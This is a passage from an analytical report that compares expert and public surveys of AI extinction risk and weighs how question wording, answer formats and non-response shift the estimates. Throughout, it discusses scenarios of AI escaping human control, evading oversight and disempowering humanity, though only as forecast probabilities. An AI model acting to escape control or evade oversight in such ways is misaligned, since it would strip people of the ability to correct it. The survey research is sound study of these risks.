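Rapid progress thus multiplies the risk by about twelve over the first few years and by five over the longer periods. With rapid progress, the annual risk is about 0.2 percentage points until 2050 and half that afterwards. With slow progress, it starts at about 0.02 points, more than doubles between 2030 and 2050, and then falls back. That pattern makes sense if the forecasters think slow progress would delay dangerous systems until after 2030 but not rule them out.

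Someone who wants a single figure has to decide how likely rapid progress is. A one-in-four chance of rapid progress, with slow progress otherwise, gives 4% by 2100 (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). Equal chances give 6%.

These forecasts are consistent with LEAP's much higher figure for a major AI-driven event by 2050, which was 62% among experts. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, whereas 50 deaths are enough to count as a major event. LEAP's experts evidently expect most AI disasters to be far too small to threaten humanity.

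### Safety leaders and well-known individuals

The highest median comes from people who have made the danger their main concern. In February 2026, attendees of an upcoming summit on existential security gave their estimates in a poll. They were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the study of existential risk, and the published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2033, compared with 2042 for the researchers in ESPAI.

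The estimates that attracted the most attention in September 2026 came from individuals. Evan Hubinger, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Financial Express reports that he also said researchers had no plan yet for making a superintelligence follow human intentions and were not clearly on track to find one. His estimate therefore depends on the belief that far more capable systems will arrive before researchers can control them.

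Days after Hubinger's post made news, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was not unreasonable. He was judging the same number for the same period, so his answer looks more like agreement with a figure already in circulation than an independent estimate. According to International Business Times Australia, he named several ways an AI could do it, including new viruses, cyberattacks and the chaos it could cause "just by talking to people".

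Others gave higher figures with different conditions. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His overall estimate would be lower if he thinks governments or companies will probably act and that this would help.

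*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano gave no number, so a reader could take "meaningful" to mean 2% or 40%.

At the other extreme, *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports a figure of below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, but gives it second-hand, with no date, deadline or definition of "doom". However, TVW quotes LeCun as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will stand between people and all the information they receive. This would be a political harm, and it could happen without a machine escaping human control.

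### The estimates side by side

The table gives medians for groups and personal estimates for individuals.

| Who was asked | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Median or personal estimate | Fieldwork or statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016, AI researchers | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | None | Human-level AI exists | 5% | 2016 |
| ESPAI 2022, AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment | None | None | 5% | June–August 2022 |
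| ESPAI 2023, AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment | None | None | 5% | October 2023 |
| ESPAI 2023, AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 years | None | 5% | October 2023 |
| ESPAI 2023, AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment because humans cannot control AI | None | None | 10% | October 2023 |
| ESPAI 2024, AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment | None | None | 10% | December 2024 |
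| XPT, AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 3% | June–October 2022 |
| XPT, superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 0.38% | June–October 2022 |
| XPT, AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | None | 12% | June–October 2022 |
| XPT, superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | None | 2.13% | June–October 2022 |
| LEAP forecasters | AI-related catastrophe on the same scale | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Slow AI progress | 0.08% / 1% / 2% | May–June 2026 |
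| LEAP forecasters | AI-related catastrophe on the same scale | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 1% / 5% / 10% | May–June 2026 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or disempowerment | 2100 | None | 25% | February 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | 10 years | None stated | Over 10% | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction | 10 years | None stated | About 10% | September 2026 |
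| Yann LeCun | "Doom", undefined | None stated | None stated | Under 0.01% | Undated |

### Which figures a reader can compare

Two figures are easiest to compare when their rows differ in only one column. The general ESPAI question had the same wording in 2022, 2023 and 2024, so those rows, but not the 2016 row, can be compared to see how opinion among publishing researchers changed. The XPT rows show how much AI experts and superforecasters differed on identical questions, and the LEAP rows show how much the same forecasters think the speed of progress matters.

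Rows that differ in two or more columns can still be compared if we know whether the differences should raise or lower the estimates. The safety leaders' 25% and the ESPAI researchers' median of 10% concern nearly the same outcome, but the leaders' estimate stops at 2100 and the researchers' has no deadline. The longer period should make the researchers' figure higher. Since it is lower, the deadline cannot explain the gap, and the leaders must be considerably more worried than the researchers were.

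Assuming rapid progress, LEAP's median forecaster gives a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050. Hubinger gives more than twice that probability to a worse outcome, with a deadline about fourteen years earlier. If they answered the same question, their probabilities would be even further apart.

XPT and LEAP are harder to compare because each of LEAP's long-range figures assumes a particular speed of AI progress. If the risk at intermediate speeds falls between the risks at the slowest and fastest speeds, LEAP's overall figure for 2100 is between 2% and 10%. The superforecasters' 2.13% is near the bottom of that range, and the XPT experts' 12% is just above it. These figures don't show that four years of rapid advances in AI have moved forecasters towards the more worried group, although differences in who took part may hide such a change.

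The ESPAI median of 5% in 2022 and the XPT experts' 3% may not conflict. The ESPAI question includes futures in which humans survive but are disempowered, and it has no deadline, both of which should raise the answer. The superforecasters' 0.38% is harder to reconcile with the ESPAI median in this way, because ESPAI respondents would have to believe that disempowerment, or extinction after 2100, is more than ten times as likely as extinction this century.

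### Which question comes nearest to hostile superintelligence

The control version of the ESPAI question comes closest. It excludes cases where a terrorist uses an obedient AI to make a virus or a government uses one to rule forever, since somebody controls the system in both. It mostly covers cases where AI itself escapes human control. But the question does not require the AI to be far more capable than humans or to have its own goals, so a respondent could be thinking of a network of ordinary automated systems that fails in a way nobody can stop.

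The version of the question that mentions loss of control had a median of 10% in 2023, compared with 5% for the general version. The narrower question should have the lower median, because loss of control is only one way in which advances in AI could cause the outcome. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each received only one version. But the versions were assigned at random, so a difference between the groups is an unlikely explanation. The mention of losing control probably made the danger easier to imagine, which is a framing effect, so the 10% should not be read as a more precise measurement of the same belief.

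A better method would be to ask for the overall probability first and then for the likely cause. Kauk put ESPAI's general question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and had them choose the main cause from four options, including the difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than humans. The median probability was 10%, and 88% of the answers gave difficulty of control as the main cause. Kauk thinks the models probably reproduce their training data, including the published surveys, so a reader who asks a chatbot for the risk may get the researchers' median back.

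Human experts could answer the same pair of questions. A researcher who gave the outcome a 10% chance, and thought there was a 60% chance that an uncontrollable superintelligence would be the cause if it happened, would give hostile superintelligence 6%. None of the human surveys in the table includes the second question. The XPT's 2022 forecasts therefore give only upper limits for extinction by a hostile superintelligence before 2100, 3% for the median AI expert and 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

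## Which worries the same experts more, near-term harm or hostile superintelligence?

More AI researchers worry about false information and other harms people cause with AI than about an AI that escapes human control, and this order holds across surveys that asked the same people about both. But being less worried about an escape doesn't mean thinking it very unlikely. About half of ESPAI 2024 respondents gave human extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

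### What ESPAI respondents call a serious concern

Besides asking for probabilities, ESPAI describes several scenarios and asks how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports the share of 2024 respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
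| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian regimes use AI to control their populations | 69–72% |
| AI increases inequality | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

The scenario closest to hostile superintelligence is a powerful AI with badly set goals, and it worries far fewer respondents than deepfakes do. Yet some of the scenarios that worry more people are also severe or distant. An engineered virus could kill millions, and a dictatorship that controls its population with AI could last for generations. Respondents seem to worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own, however severe the harm.

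Worry about badly set goals is still common. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 at least a third of respondents were seriously concerned about each of the eleven scenarios listed. In 2024, 83% were seriously concerned about false information, such as deepfakes, and 46% about badly set goals. These shares add up to 129%, so if the same respondents rated both scenarios, at least 29% were seriously concerned about both. That is at least three in five of those concerned about badly set goals.

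### Safety research and the pace of development

In the same survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in ESPAI 2016.

These majorities don't show which harm the researchers had in mind. The 2021 paper's survey described safety as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Someone who fears a superintelligence would want more of this work, as would someone who worries only about medical software that misreads scans.

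Researchers agree much less about how fast AI should develop. ESPAI asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%. Since 72% wanted more safety research and only 34% wanted slower development, many respondents must think safety research can keep up without a slowdown.

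Playtech reports that in the much smaller Cybernews poll of October 2026, nearly four in ten respondents wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down. Most respondents thought the main dangers were how people use AI and its effects on society.

### The University College London survey

Critics of ESPAI often cite a survey in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues ran it at University College London (UCL) and reported it in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, about five months before ESPAI 2024, and they offered no payment.

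The researchers report a response rate of 7.6%, counting all 7,595 people who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 completed responses from people who had consented, or 4.3% of those invited. About 77% of these respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The survey was only in English, and the researchers expect that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer.

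One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 respondents answered it in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The table shows the four most common categories and four that relate to advanced AI or loss of control.

| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Criminals or others who use AI to do harm | 10.6% |
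| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | AI that replaces workers | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

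The 3.4% is a low estimate of how many respondents worried most about losing control of AI, because the researchers counted several related worries separately. If no answer fell into more than one of the last four categories, they would total 10.4% of answers, about as many as malicious use. If the categories overlapped completely, the total would be only 4%. Even 10.4% would be too high a measure of fear of hostile superintelligence, because some respondents who wrote about alignment meant present systems that make important decisions. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so harmful or careless use of AI was clearly the more common worry.

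Some respondents dismissed the fear of hostile superintelligence. One wrote that they worried about how people deploy much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not about a superintelligent AI going rogue. When respondents chose harms from a list, their top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The British public had chosen the same three in a 2023 survey.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology rather than a potential superintelligence, but their data only partly support this. In their survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans at most mental tasks, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, and a person can expect it without expecting a superintelligence. But those who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk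 or alignment more often than those who disagreed (5% against 1%), and named hype much less often (2% against 10%). Researchers' worries therefore depend partly on how far they expect AI to advance.

A more select group gave very different answers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the interviews were about that subject, and the researchers could name it as one of several grave risks, whereas the UCL respondents had to name one worry without a prompt. Yet the dangers these 25 raised most often were the concentration of power and rapid, secret progress, which exist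 even if AI obeys its owners.

### Why a low rank and a 10% probability are compatible

Answers to "What one thing most worries you?" show people's top worry, but not how probable they think the others are. Someone whose top worry about driving to work is traffic jams may still wear a seat belt because they take the risk of a crash seriously. If every UCL respondent had put the chance of extinction at 10% but thought about deepfakes more often, none would have named extinction.

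Besides a harm's probability, researchers deciding how much to worry may weigh how bad it would be, how soon it might come, and whether it is their job to prevent it. Deepfakes already exist, so the only uncertainty is how much damage they will do. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be far worse, but it may be decades away or never arrive.

ESPAI's questions about concern cover thirty years, whereas its general question about extinction or disempowerment has no deadline. A researcher who expects superintelligence in fifty years could therefore consistently answer "a little concern" to the first and 10% to the second. Part of that 10% may also come from causes other than badly set goals.

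The UCL answers suggest that people's work and circumstances influence what they worry about. Researchers at companies named jobs more often than other respondents (9% versus 7%), and almost none of them named environmental damage. Women named bias twice as often as men (8% versus 4%). Two-thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the effects. A researcher who builds image generators may well name deepfakes first because they feel responsible for them, without having considered whether other harms are more likely.

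Specialists in AI risk also don't always worry most about the risks they consider most severe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that dangerous capabilities were among the most severe risks in the Delphi study, but more experts chose disinformation as a top concern.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to ESPAI's request for probabilities because they think it hides how uncertain researchers are and how much their views vary. That is a fair criticism of a single median. But a question that lets respondents name only one worry leaves out all their others, so it cannot replace a question about probability. Readers need the probability for a baseline, though the UCL answers may be more useful to a government that wants to know what researchers would like it to address first.

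### When the less likely harm has the larger expected loss

The expected loss from a harm is its probability multiplied by its size. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that crimes and accidents involving AI will kill 100,000 people by 2050, and sees a 1% chance that AI will kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, by the same date. (The first pair of numbers is invented, while 1% is the LEAP forecasters' median for a catastrophe of that size if AI progress is slow.) The expected losses are:

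- crimes and accidents: 0.90 × 100,000 = 90,000 deaths
- catastrophe: 0.01 × 800,000,000 = 8,000,000 deaths

The catastrophe is ninety times less likely, but its expected loss is almost ninety times larger. The two expected losses would be equal if the probability of catastrophe were about 0.011%. A person who puts it below 0.01%, as Yann LeCun reportedly does for "doom", would expect more deaths from crimes and accidents. Whether people should worry more about hostile superintelligence than near-term harm therefore depends heavily on a probability that experts cannot measure, and their estimates of it differ by a factor of thousands.

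The best use of the next dollar also depends on how much of each expected loss it can prevent, not only on which loss is larger. If a safety programme could halve the deaths from crimes and accidents, it would save 45,000 expected lives. If the best available programme against the catastrophe could only lower its probability from 1% to 0.999%, it would save 8,000. The researcher in the example could then spend their career on fraud and accidents and still believe that the catastrophe is the graver danger. If the programme against the catastrophe could lower the probability to 0.9%, it would save 800,000 expected lives and be the better choice.

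### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract from harms AI is already causing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writes that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. In a more academic version of this criticism, O'Donovan and colleagues say that the field of AI safety has prioritised speculative, long-term risks over immediate ones that affect some groups more than others. They want policymakers to work on the risks that already concern the public.

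The charge of distraction rests on the assumption that more worry about extinction leaves less for fraud or discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms to society, or stressed its benefits. They then rated their concern about various risks.

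Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read. Headlines about catastrophe raised their concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge because participants were randomly assigned to groups, so differences between the groups can show what the headlines caused, which an ordinary opinion poll cannot do.

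A more recent poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), fits the result. It found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, but they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. The poll appeared on 30 September, after weeks of prominent warnings about extinction, which had evidently not stopped people from worrying about misuse.

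Hoes and Gilardi tested the public, not experts, so their experiments can't show whether years of debate about superintelligence have changed what researchers study. The survey evidence on researchers is weaker but also gives little sign of a trade-off. Many ESPAI respondents must be seriously concerned about both deepfakes and badly set goals. In the UCL survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable named privacy as their main worry more often than those who didn't (5% against 2%), and they also worried more about existential risk. Neither survey shows what caused these worries.

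The experiments, which showed people a few headlines in an online survey, also cannot show whether the warnings distract institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for automated welfare decisions, and a research council has limited money for grants. To detect such effects, researchers would have to compare how legislators and funders divided their time and money before and after warnings about extinction became common. Some measures would address both near-term harm and hostile superintelligence. For example, an independent audit of a powerful model could look for discrimination as well as for signs that the model evades human control.

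## How much do the answers depend on who is asked and how?

The wording of a question can double the median estimate of extinction risk from AI, and in one experiment changing the answer format cut the estimates almost a millionfold. Estimates also depend on who is asked. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, while the audience at a Harvard event in 2026 gave about 50% in reply to nearly the same question. But some figures are much less sensitive to these choices than others.

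### The three ESPAI questions about extinction

In 2023, the median answer to ESPAI's question about "human inability to control" AI was 10%, while the median for its broader question about AI advances in general was 5%. This is inconsistent, because the broader outcome includes the narrower one and must be at least as probable. The narrower wording probably made the danger easier to picture. AI Impacts reports the same two medians for 2022, when a smaller group of researchers answered, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

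The median answer doubled from 5% to 10% when the question was about control, which makes the effect of wording look larger than it is. Grace and colleagues found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. A median of 10% requires at least half of the answers to be 10% or more, so the 51.4% must belong to the version about control. The wording therefore moved at most about 14 in every 100 respondents to 10% or more. The median doubled because few people choose numbers between 5% and 10%.

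The third question adds a 100-year limit, which should have lowered the answers but hardly did. Respondents may think that most of the danger falls within the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, concedes in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the probability refers to literal extinction. Some respondents described other terrible outcomes in their comments, and she sees some evidence that extinction accounts for only a small part of it.

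### Every task or every occupation

The forecasts of when machines will match humans are much more inconsistent. One ESPAI question is about when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is about when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The table shows the year by which respondents gave each event a 50% chance. The dates from surveys up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those from the 2024 survey come from Portfolio.

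| Round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The organisers don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues add that some people may associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work. Others may have thought about when employers would replace their staff, although the question asked only when this would be feasible.

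The list of occupations is probably an important cause. Someone who has just imagined a machine performing surgery thinks of obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. If so, concrete detail led to later forecasts here for the same reason that it raised the estimates for loss of control, which is that people gave more weight to what they could picture.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining both questions into a range, with a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range conveys the uncertainty better than either date alone. Timing also matters for estimates of extinction risk by 2100, because machines that reach human level in 2042 would have almost six decades to cause a catastrophe before then, compared with two years if they reach it in 2098.

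The answer format also affects the dates. For each milestone, half of the respondents name the year by which it will have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other half give its probability within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 or 50 years. In 2023 the first group gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second group gave the same chance within 34 years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the organisers give both equal weight. The combined figure in 2022 was 37 years, longer than either of these, so researchers moved their forecasts closer to the present between the two rounds.

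### Percentages or "1 in X"

Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the XPT forecasting tournament, found the most extreme effect of question format. They showed a group of respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for probabilities of extinction in the form "1 in X". According to AI Impacts, the answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than with a different prompt. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, which would turn 5% into 0.000005%, or 1 in 20 million.

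Critics of ESPAI could conclude that people unused to probabilities write "5%" when they mean "extremely unlikely". Grace replies that someone who had 0.0001% in mind but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. She also doesn't think the many answers of 10% or 50% can be failed attempts to write a tiny number. She adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable.

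Grace's first two points refute the idea that respondents round a tiny number up to 5%. But many people may have no number in mind before they take the survey, and may then choose one that feels low on the scale they are given. 5% feels low among whole percentages, but after an example about lightning, 1 in 10 million may feel low and 5% recklessly high. Grace's argument doesn't rule this out, because these people aren't misreporting a belief they already held.

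The low answers have the same weakness. The experiment changed the examples and the format at the same time, and an example about lightning encourages people to rank extinction below a freak accident. The answers might have been far higher if the example had been the 1-in-13 chance of drawing an ace from a pack of cards.

Grace also argues that if 5% were a careless mistake, people who had thought longer about the subject would have corrected it. But respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who find an idea alarming are more likely to keep thinking about it than people who find it silly.

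The superforecasters in XPT provide a better check because they regularly work with small probabilities. Their median probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. That is about a thirteenth of 5%, but roughly 76,000 times higher than 1 in 20 million. This supports the suspicion that less practised people overstate small risks, but not by nearly a factor of a million. So Grace is right that the experiment doesn't overturn the ESPAI median, but she is too confident that format is not a big issue. The organisers could test the effect of format in the next round by randomly assigning respondents to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", each with and without examples.

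A fixed list of answers can also limit what experts can express. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) objects to a LEAP question that describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and makes respondents choose between them. A panellist who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes has no suitable answer. The same problem affects LEAP's forecast of a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, because progress could be slower than the scenario describes.

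### People who don't reply

Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey have different opinions from those who don't. If mostly angry customers fill in a restaurant's questionnaire, the food will seem worse than it is, even if many of them reply. A low response rate allows for such a bias but doesn't prove it exists.

ESPAI's response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. About 14% of those invited to ESPAI 2023 reached the last question, whereas the University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues got usable answers from only 4.3%.

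The invitation did not mention risk, but people could still look at the first few pages of the survey and leave. About 15% of those who looked at questions left without answering any. Extinction first came up on the third page, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have left because of the subject. Some recipients may have recognised the organisers as part of the AI safety community. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic difference in response, though she doesn't consider this a careful experiment.

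Some demographic groups were also less likely to reply. Women participated at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia participated at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower participation makes the published estimate of that risk slightly too low.

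A few researchers decline the survey on principle. In 2024 the organisers asked people who had declined for their reasons, and two of the twelve who answered objected to the likely consequences of such research, including more attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace infers from this tiny sample that objectors might make up about 10% of non-respondents, although she thinks the true share is probably lower.

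### How far could the missing answers move the median?

Suppose that 10% of the non-respondents put the risk near zero and the rest think like the people who replied. Out of every 1,000 researchers invited in 2023, about 150 replied and 850 did not, so 85 of the non-respondents are sceptics. If everyone had answered, the sceptics' answers would be the lowest, and the other 915 would follow the pattern of the actual replies. The median is the 500th answer from the bottom, which is the 415th of those 915, or the 45th percentile of the actual replies. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile was still 5%, so the median would not change.

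If silent sceptics make up a fraction *w* of everyone invited, and the actual replies are ranked from lowest to highest, the true median is a fraction (0.5 − *w*) / (1 − *w*) of the way up the ranking. The table applies this formula to both rounds.

| Non-respondents who put the risk near zero | 2023: percentile of actual replies | 2023: true median | 2024: percentile of actual replies | 2024: true median |
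|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45th | 5% | 45th | Below 10% |
| 25% | 37th | 5% or less | 35th | Below 10% |
| 50% | 13th | 5% or less | 9th | Below 10% |
| 60% | None | Near zero | None | Near zero |

The 5% median of 2023 is thus fairly robust, but the 10% median of 2024 is not. In 2024, 49% of respondents gave less than 10%, so the median would drop below 10% if only about 2% of the non-respondents were sceptics. The response rate also fell by a third between the two rounds. If the researchers who stopped replying were mostly unworried, their absence alone could have raised the median from 5% to 10%.

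The researchers who didn't reply could also be more worried than those who did. If a quarter of the non-respondents in 2024 put the risk at 25% or higher, and the rest resembled the respondents, the median for both groups combined would be at about the 65th percentile of the actual replies. The answer at that percentile is still below 25%, because only 26% of respondents gave 25% or more.

These calculations cover only people the organisers invited. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented among them, as they were in the Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues. They know the newest systems best, but they also have salaries and shares at stake, so it is hard to guess whether including more of them would raise or lower the median.

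Interviews with such staff don't fill the gap. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes videos that the non-profit Palisade Research made with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, a figure he called absurdly high. But Palisade found the participants through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that mainly people with something to say agreed to take part and that safety teams are over-represented.

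### Respondents who had hardly thought about it

The best evidence against self-selection comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. ESPAI includes a question about how much thought people have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023, those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning they had discussed the subject a few times at most, gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group. These people are very unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey because they were worried about extinction, which the invitation didn't mention.

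At the other end of the scale, 10.3% of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of AI safety specialists. Even if all of these respondents answered above the median, removing them would move the median only to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which was still 5%.

The same result weakens the claim that the median reflects expertise. If researchers who can barely remember thinking about the question give the same median as everyone else, the figure does not seem to depend on specialised study of the risk. Their general knowledge of machine learning may be enough for a reasonable first guess. Or 5% may be what people say when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but putting the identical question to engineers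 or biologists with no background in AI could. If they also gave 5%, the figure would depend little on knowledge of AI.

Respondents may also repeat numbers they have seen elsewhere. The invitations link to earlier rounds of ESPAI, and the first round was among the most discussed papers of 2017, though Grace points out that the linked documents don't emphasise extinction. The language models Kauk questioned are a clearer case, because 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. When many respondents rely on the same source, their agreement adds less evidence than the same number of independent answers would.

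### Two weak samples

The Harvard audience is an extreme case of self-selection. About 180 people came to a public lecture in March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares also co-wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who moderated the discussion. They analysed responses from the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, only eight of whom were faculty members or academic researchers.

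Before the talk, the median answer was already in the 40–60% range. The question added the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which excludes some ways people might prevent a catastrophe. Respondents also had to choose one of seven ranges, and 40–60% was the middle one, labelled "roughly a coin flip". Anyone unsure who chose the middle range therefore gave an answer about ten times the researchers' median.

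Answers can also vary widely with who is asked, even when the wording stays the same. Another question at the event asked whether people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the words of the 2023 statement that Hinton and Bengio signed. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed. In other surveys, 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 agreed with the same sentence. The surveys took place in different years, but time alone can't explain the gaps, since the lowest figure doesn't come from the oldest survey.

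After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median rose to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Some people may have felt social pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous. ESPAI respondents who had thought little about the question might also change their answers after an hour of argument, as the newcomers did, so their 5% median may not be stable.

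In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled a more suitable group, authors of AI papers, but questioned only 103 of them. Of these, 30% found a major risk from self-improving AI very plausible. Even if the respondents were a random sample of such authors, the 95% margin of error on that figure would be about nine percentage points, compared with at most about 2.5 points for the combined ESPAI answers of 2024. The poll also followed weeks of news about resignations and warnings, which may have influenced who took part and how they answered.

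The poll's definitions differ from ESPAI's too. Cybernews asked about a system that matches a well-trained human across a broad range of intellectual tasks, a much lower standard than ESPAI's, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply. Playtech reports that about 22% of the poll's respondents said artificial general intelligence already exists, whereas the researchers ESPAI surveyed gave machines a 50% chance of meeting its standard by 2042.

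Reporters also summarised the results differently. Playtech led with the nearly 40% of researchers who wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same poll, reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development. Both are correct, because another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause.

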